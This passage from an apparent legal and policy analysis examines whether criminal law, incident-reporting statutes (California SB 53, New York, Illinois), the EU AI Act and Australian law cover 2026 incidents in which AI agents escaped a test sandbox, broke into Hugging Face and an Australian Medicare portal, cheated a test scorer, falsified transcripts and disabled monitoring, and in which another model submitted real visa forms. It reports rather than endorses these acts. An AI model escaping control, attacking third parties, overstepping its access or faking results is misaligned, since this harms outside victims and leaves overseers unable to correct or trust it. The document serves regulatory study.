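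The government had seemed ready to use the CFAA against AI-enabled hacking. An executive order of 2 June told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should focus on people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it couldn't punish developers who lawfully made something that a criminal then took and changed. That position is sensible for stolen models, but it doesn't address OpenAI's model, which no criminal took.

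Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, is more open to a prosecution. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to consider making an example of the company. Greater damage would make them more willing to prosecute, but the intent would still be missing.

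### A crime only if someone chose it

Most of the 2026 commentary agrees that computer-crime law is a poor fit for intrusions that no person intended. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. An exception is the legal news site Above the Law, which said the elements of the offence looked satisfied. That reading is fair if you consider only what happened to Hugging Face's servers, but much harder to defend once you ask who intended it.

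The gap widens as the harm gets worse. Under the CFAA, a person who deliberately sends destructive code to a hospital and recklessly causes a death can go to prison for life. If an escaped agent sends the same code and nobody at the developer intended any damage, that offence doesn't apply. Neither does the reckless-damage offence, because nobody intended the access. Other criminal laws, such as manslaughter, might still apply to the death, but if the agent only shut down the hospital's computers, there might be no crime.

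According to Mills, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Naming operators would settle who accessed the computer, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the operator intended the access unless Congress also changed the required state of mind. An offence of recklessly running an agent that breaks into someone else's computer would cover the July facts much more directly. It would also have to let developers test dangerous abilities carefully, since otherwise their safest legal choice would be not to test for them at all.

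## State incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to report serious accidents to the state since 1 January 2026. When OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, the state said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York and Illinois have copied California's definitions almost word for word into laws that take effect in January 2027.

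Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they are doing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", arguing that it makes sense to collect evidence first because legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. The law did poorly by that standard in its first summer, because it did not clearly require a report on the best-documented AI escape so far.

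### Whom SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework and follow it.

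These definitions cover internal use. A developer's duties can begin when it starts training a model, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI therefore could not avoid SB 53 by arguing that its research model had no customers, though that argument would probably work under Colorado's automated-decision statute. It could dispute whether the model had passed the computing threshold, which outsiders can't easily check.

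Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
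- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The July agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. The legislature had this kind of conduct in mind, but the damage was far smaller than it envisioned.

### Testing the July incident against the definitions

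A developer must report any "critical safety incident", and the statute lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model behaves.
2. Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
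4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The provision on weights is the easiest to rule out, because the July attack injured nobody. It would not have applied even if the agents had copied OpenAI's most capable model onto a stranger's server, until somebody got hurt. This is a serious gap, because a developer may be unable to switch off a model running on someone else's machines. SB 53's separate rules for whistleblowers use a wider definition, which also covers interference with a model's weights that damages property (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*).

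The catastrophic-risk provision doesn't fit either. Hugging Face's cleanup was expensive, but it cost far less than $1 billion. The statute defines the risk by its scale, so it is hard to say that the risk materialised in July when neither the casualties nor the damage did, though a lawyer might argue that the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack materialised on a small scale. Even an escaped agent that destroyed $800 million worth of business records without injuring anyone would not meet the threshold.

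The July incident is naturally described as a loss of control, a term SB 53 doesn't define. A definition would not have brought the incident under the provision, which applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

That condition was added in the final amendments, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary published after the signing. A California State Assembly committee analysis says the change limits some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill as a whole became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Without the injury condition, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July incident.

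Some filter is reasonable, because agents often ignore instructions in trivial ways and a state office that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. But injury is a poor filter for containment failures, because it depends on which computer the agent happens to reach. The same escape, caused by the same developer mistake, would be reportable if it stopped a ventilator but not if it stopped a web server.

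### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Only the deception provision might have required a report in July, because it applies even if no one was harmed. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives the example of a model that lies about how well safety controls are working during routine testing.

Many of the July agents were trying to get their cheating past the test's scorer, so they had something to hide from OpenAI. The sandbox they left was plainly one of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether the agents would deceive the company, so the exception for evaluations should not apply. Hundreds of agents also mounted a cyberattack that no human had ordered, which would give a state lawyer very strong evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

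The word "deceptive" makes the statute hard to apply here. The agents got out through a software flaw, which is closer to breaking out than to deceiving anyone. At Hugging Face they took credentials, and using someone else's credentials is a form of deception, but the statute requires deception "against the frontier developer".

The cheating fits better because it would have fooled OpenAI. But a scorer measures performance, and it isn't obviously a control or a monitor. The state could reply that developers choose their safeguards partly based on test results, so a model that fakes its results undermines them. That argument would be strong if a model had hidden a dangerous ability. But these agents were trying to look better at hacking than they were, and if OpenAI had believed them, it would have had more reason to guard them closely.

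OpenAI could also argue, though weakly, that the evaluation exception applies because it had asked its models to break through security and they did. The exception covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and in any case Hugging Face was not part of the test. If the exception covered every cyber test, it would exempt the tests most likely to end in an intrusion.

On the published facts, the case against a duty to report is slightly stronger, so the state's position is defensible. The transcripts could change that if they show agents deliberately hiding their activity from OpenAI's staff. No court has interpreted the provision.

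The deception provision fits OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring better than the July attack. The agents in the October disclosure were acting against OpenAI's own oversight, apparently outside any test of whether they would do so. The state would still have to show that their behavior demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the October incident under SB 53, because the reports are confidential.

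### What a report would have achieved

California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If that period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace its credentials, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public about the incident.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer faces a faster deadline and must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this deadline covers only critical safety incidents, so for most escapes it would start only after someone had been injured or killed. For example, a developer might discover that its agent is inside a hospital's network and could shut down the intensive care unit. If nobody has been injured yet, neither the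 loss-of-control provision nor the 24-hour deadline applies, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

The report needs only the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have submitted one. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

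California's public-records law does not apply to these reports. From January 2027, the office will instead produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. It may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. If the Australian breach had been reportable, OpenAI could have complied by reporting it to California without notifying Australia.

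California investigated the July attack, but it had to request the facts from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. SB 53's loss-of-control provision would not have required OpenAI to report any of the 80-plus losses of control alleged in the lawsuit unless someone was hurt.

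### Duties that apply without an injury

Other parts of SB 53 are more useful for an incident like July's. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is one of the few legal duties in the United States that can alert a government to a dangerous internal model before it escapes.

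However, the office receives a summary of the developer's own assessment. A company that believed its sandbox would hold might conclude that a hacking test posed no catastrophic risk, and its summary would then give the office little reason for concern. This duty also doesn't give the office power to stop a test.

A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor tests like the one in July, leaving the monitors off could have violated SB 53 even though nobody was hurt. But developers write their own frameworks and can make them harder to violate by keeping the commitments vague.

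SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new model that a developer makes available to others. OpenAI would have had to produce one for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not for the research model that did most of the damage.

The ban on false statements may matter most in court. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers are also liable for false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

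The ban might apply to OpenAI's claims about its monitoring and sandboxes, which California is already challenging in court. OpenAI could argue that those claims were about ordinary computer security, not the risk of 50 deaths. The state would reply that the statute lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and that sandboxes are meant to prevent such evasion. The state's reading seems better for a model with advanced hacking skills, but the state would need to find the exact statements and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them.

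### What California lost with SB 1047

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047. He is right about incident reporting. The version the legislature passed in August 2024 would have given developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. Such incidents included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

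An event could qualify without injuring anyone, as long as it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The July incident would very probably have qualified, because agents that escape, organise themselves and attack an outside company for days are strong evidence that a worse attack is possible. OpenAI might have argued that an intrusion at a software company did not demonstrate an increased risk of critical harm.

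It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and misuse, and make sure they could shut it down completely. OpenAI was able to shut its model down in July, but it didn't realise for more than a week what the agents were doing. A developer could also take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and still run a test that was careless about one company's servers.

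In an unusual step, eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also feared that its fixed computing threshold would eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that had become dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

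SB 53 also uses a fixed computing threshold, so the veto did not solve that problem. These objections also don't justify letting a developer keep quiet about a failed safeguard. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose June 2025 report recommended incident reporting as a priority, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. California could have kept SB 1047's definition of an incident and dropped the bill's other duties.

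### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to having a law that covered the July attack. In 2025, its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that defined an incident in much the same way as SB 1047. That version, as published by the New York State Senate, covers autonomous behaviour that no user requested and the critical failure of controls, if the incident gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had 72 hours to notify the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

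Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it brought key definitions into line with California's. The earlier version would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, so by the end of March 2026 at the latest, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* postponed that to 1 January 2027. New York therefore dropped a definition that would probably have covered the July attack, and delayed a law that would have been in force by then.

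Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents reached the internet. The act lists the same four kinds of incident. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the act's start date as 1 January 2027, although some of its duties begin a year later.

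| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and outside audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | Same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training |
| Reportable incidents | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four |
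| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
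| Would it have covered the July attack? | Probably not; only the deception provision is arguable | Not yet in force; same weakness | Not yet in force; same weakness |

New York and Illinois improve on California's reporting deadline, but only for incidents that qualify. They give developers less time to report, and their 72 hours start once the developer knows enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it riskier to leave an alert uninvestigated. In California, a developer can argue that it hadn't yet discovered an incident, even if its staff had seen worrying alerts.

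New York also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their safety frameworks, and they need the office's agreement to set their own schedule for internal-use summaries. More importantly, the new office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and it might use this power to ask about escapes that injured nobody. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition, but the office would have a decent argument because the statute authorises new requirements that promote safety and transparency. The law covers only models with some connection to New York, which could be a bigger obstacle for an internal test run entirely elsewhere.

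Because the three laws are similar, developers can use one set of definitions. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as a basis for a de facto national standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good reason to prefer disclosure to technical standards, but it does not justify waiting for an injury before requiring disclosure, a condition that New York and Illinois copied from California.

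By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "critical safety incident", so any change to that definition will probably have to start in the legislature. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

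## European Union rules and incidents that cross borders

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against developers of the largest models. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025. Unlike SB 53, they arguably required a report even though nobody was hurt. However, that argument depends on a definition that legislators wrote for a different kind of technology.

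The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one based in San Francisco. Most countries have no such law. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June, Australia had to rely on its ordinary criminal and privacy law and on the company's willingness to cooperate.

### What the AI Act requires

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could damage health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale in the EU.

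Article 55 requires the provider, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market, to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

OpenAI's July test was broadly the kind of evaluation that the Act calls for. But the duty to reduce systemic risk covers risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. The AI Office could therefore argue that a provider breached Article 55 by running hacking agents in a weak sandbox, even if none escaped.

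### A definition written for AI systems

The reporting duty depends on what counts as a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines one as an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
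- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry has complained about the resulting confusion.

A bigger problem is the phrase "AI system" in the definition of a serious incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) traces the problem to how the Act was drafted. Legislators first wrote rules for systems with a specific purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added a section on general-purpose models, which the Act treats as components of systems. That section requires reports of serious incidents, but they did not adapt the definition to models.

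The July attack fits the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" poorly. It killed no one, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. Herbosch sees no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. Read literally, the Act therefore did not require a report.

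The EU's definition of a serious incident is still wider than California's in one respect. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so an agent that opened thousands of patients' records in a German hospital might well cause one. SB 53's loss-of-control provision would cover the same event only if somebody was injured.

The Commission has tried to close the gap for cyberattacks. Under its guidelines on general-purpose models, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. Its examples include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, in which someone, or the model itself, copies them out of a secure environment. It is unclear whether this covers attacks by a model or only attacks on one. Herbosch argues that the word "self" shows that the model can be the attacker. This is weak evidence, because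 a model that copies itself out compromises its own developer's security, not a third party's.

The EU's Code of Practice provides better support. The Commission has approved this voluntary document, which providers can follow to show they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Under Measure 9.3, signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches that their model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly. An attack by the model on another company easily fits that description.

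Herbosch thinks the July breach was serious enough because of the number of agents, the controls they evaded, and the transcripts some of them falsified. (The falsified transcripts would also help California argue that the agents deceived OpenAI under SB 53.) But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. EU judges interpret laws in the light of their purpose, which could support counting the breach, since a reporting system that missed the best-documented AI escape would not achieve much. But judges might be more reluctant to uphold a fine that depended on stretching the Act's definition.

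OpenAI's reporting shows the practical effect of this uncertainty. It reported the Hugging Face attack, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office already knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Herbosch writes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

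### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists them as weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk based on what a model can do. The framework must include at least one tier that no current model has reached and estimate when the company's models might reach it.

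The Code's security provisions also treat a model as a possible insider threat and call for sandboxing measures such as virtual machines. These provisions are mainly meant to stop a model from copying out its own parameters, so they would not necessarily cover an agent that attacks a third party without doing so.

Reporting deadlines depend on the harm, and run from the time the company learns that its model was involved.

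| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so its first report would have been due on 25 July, ten days earlier than under SB 53. The Code also requires updates until an incident is resolved and a final report afterwards. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

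The table does not include loss of control. Signatories have to plan for it, but Measure 9.3 does not clearly require them to report an agent that resists shutdown for a day without breaching anyone's security or causing one of the other listed harms. Herbosch would extend the reporting duty to such cases and thinks a generous reading of the Act might already cover them.

### Models that nobody can buy

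All these duties apply only to models the Act covers, and the Act is mostly about models on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A separate provision exempts testing before release, except testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for trials deliberately arranged outside a laboratory. The July test was not such a trial, though one could argue that it ended up in real-world conditions once the agents reached the internet.

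OpenAI never meant to release the research model. The Act's preamble suggests that the duties do not apply to a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. OpenAI could rely on the first two conditions, but the third would be harder to satisfy if an escaped agent had read personal data.

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes the July case easier for the AI Office. OpenAI released Sol publicly on 9 July, a day after the agents reached the internet and two days before they got inside Hugging Face's own systems. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but the definition covers incidents that a model leads to indirectly. Herbosch argues that once Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, the report also had to cover the research model, because a report that omitted the main attacker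 would hardly contain the "relevant information".

OpenAI could reply that Sol was not yet on the market when the escape began. Herbosch notes that some legal writers answer that the duties already apply while a company is developing a model it plans to sell in the EU, even if regulators can't enforce them until the release. The preamble supports this view, since it calls for a report when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident.

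The EU rules may apply to the research model for another reason. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large training run as part of the same model's life cycle. If the research model shared its original training run with a product on sale in Europe, the AI Office could call it an unreleased version of a covered model. That argument fails if OpenAI trained the research model separately.

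An incident that involved only a separately trained internal model would probably fall outside the reporting duty, however much damage it did. A developer might use its most capable model for in-house research for months and never sell it. The EU's rules are weaker here than SB 53, which applies from the start of training whether or not the developer plans a release.

### The AI Office's powers and first investigation

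The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

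Ordering a model's withdrawal from the market has no effect if the model was never on the market. To change how a company runs its internal tests, the AI Office would have to use its power to require risk reduction. That power could support an order to isolate test machines or keep monitors running, but only if EU rules cover the model.

In October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews first reported the requests in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

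The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris, so even that question may not have a simple answer. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

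The same sources thought the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. In October, legal experts had questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because at both companies they happened during tests.

OpenAI would have a further defence against a fine. Article 55 already applied in July, but the article on fines did not take effect until 2 August, and EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided for at the time of the conduct. The Commission might answer that weak testing practices continued after that date, or that OpenAI still owed it a report on RubyGems. It would have a stronger case if either company gave incomplete or misleading answers to the October requests, since the Act allows a separate fine for that.

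### An American agent in an Australian portal

An existing law lets the EU threaten a company's access to a large market. Australia's experience was more typical for a foreign government.

Around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later.

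The Code of Practice would have given OpenAI five days to report the breach, if it was serious enough and the model was covered. But OpenAI would have owed that report to the EU rather than Australia. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but does not require it to warn anyone. Australia's own handling added to the delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

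Australian criminal law could apply even though OpenAI ran the agent from abroad, because the Criminal Code covers computer offences committed overseas if the result occurs in Australia. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* identifies two relevant offences, unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised modification of data. The law firm warns that prosecutors must prove a person intended the access or modification, which is difficult when a model acts outside its instructions. Prosecutors in Britain and the United States face much the same problem.

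Australia has an unusual rule that lets a prosecutor establish a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. If managers at a developer had repeatedly tolerated AI agents breaking into outside systems, that could help prove intent. However, an employee, officer or legal agent of the company must still have carried out the act, and a court would have to decide whether software can take that person's place.

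Privacy law offered little more. Australian law, like the GDPR, makes whoever holds personal information responsible for securing it, and here the holder was Services Australia. Australians can sue over serious invasions of privacy, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. Sparke Helmore adds that an individual would struggle to get evidence of what an AI company had done.

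A government would also have trouble getting evidence. Australian police can't search an office in San Francisco and would have to ask American authorities for help. American courts generally don't enforce another country's criminal fines, so a fine would matter only if OpenAI had money in Australia or wanted to keep doing business there. California's lawsuit could affect OpenAI's tests more directly than an Australian prosecution, because a San Francisco judge can give the company orders.

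Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November the Guardian was reporting that it would not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was because the company had broken no law.

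### Australia's planned law

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the Australian government's own procedures were better suited to attacks by malicious hackers than to an incident of this kind. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the multi-agency review.

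The review advises the Australian government to encourage frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in the country "to maximise leverage" over them. It also recommends considering compulsory reporting of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, with fixed deadlines.

The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers would have to report incidents to the government quickly, allow independent evaluation and maintain security controls at every stage of development. The security requirement could cover an internal test like the one in June, though lawmakers would have to specify whether it applies to tests run entirely overseas.

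Australia is also considering a crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anybody intended the intrusion. Australia has taken a similar approach to foreign bribery since 2024, holding companies responsible for bribes paid on their behalf unless they had adequate procedures to prevent them.

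Experts disagree about how much a criminal offence would add. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be "much more useful", according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. He compares the choice to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard can lead to a criminal charge. That division suits containment failures, because most of those disclosed in 2026 did little damage and a regulator could penalise poor controls without first securing a criminal conviction.

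### China and South Korea

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's main regulation, in force since August 2023, requires providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Part of that assessment is whether the model upholds "core socialist values".

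China has since started to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Non-binding guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they recommend compulsory tests for catastrophic risks. The 2023 regulation doesn't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so it wouldn't cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

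South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to manage risks throughout a system's life and to have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so South Korea has a clearer claim over a foreign developer than Australia had in June. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

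## Proposals for reporting incidents and near misses

In late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw that an agent broke the rules by reaching the internet. No American law clearly required the company to tell anyone. A government office that received a report might have asked what OpenAI planned to change before its next hacking test. Most of the recent proposals would cover an escape like this, but they differ on how soon the developer must report it, who receives the report and whether anyone can use it in court.

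### Whether an escape is enough

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents as events that caused harm or could have. In October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA adopted a definition that doesn't mention harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows a hacker's hidden instructions, because someone directed the agent.

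The agencies use "near-miss" for an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, such as an agent nearly breaking out before staff shut it down. The May escape was therefore an incident under the federal definition, although it was a near miss in the usual sense.

A reporting requirement triggered only by hacking would be too narrow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

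Requiring reports only about products would also miss many incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends compulsory reporting modelled on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, but the requirement would begin only after a developer has deployed a system, so it would not cover OpenAI's internal research model.

The federal guidance is voluntary. After the visa episode, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process.

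### What aviation does

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

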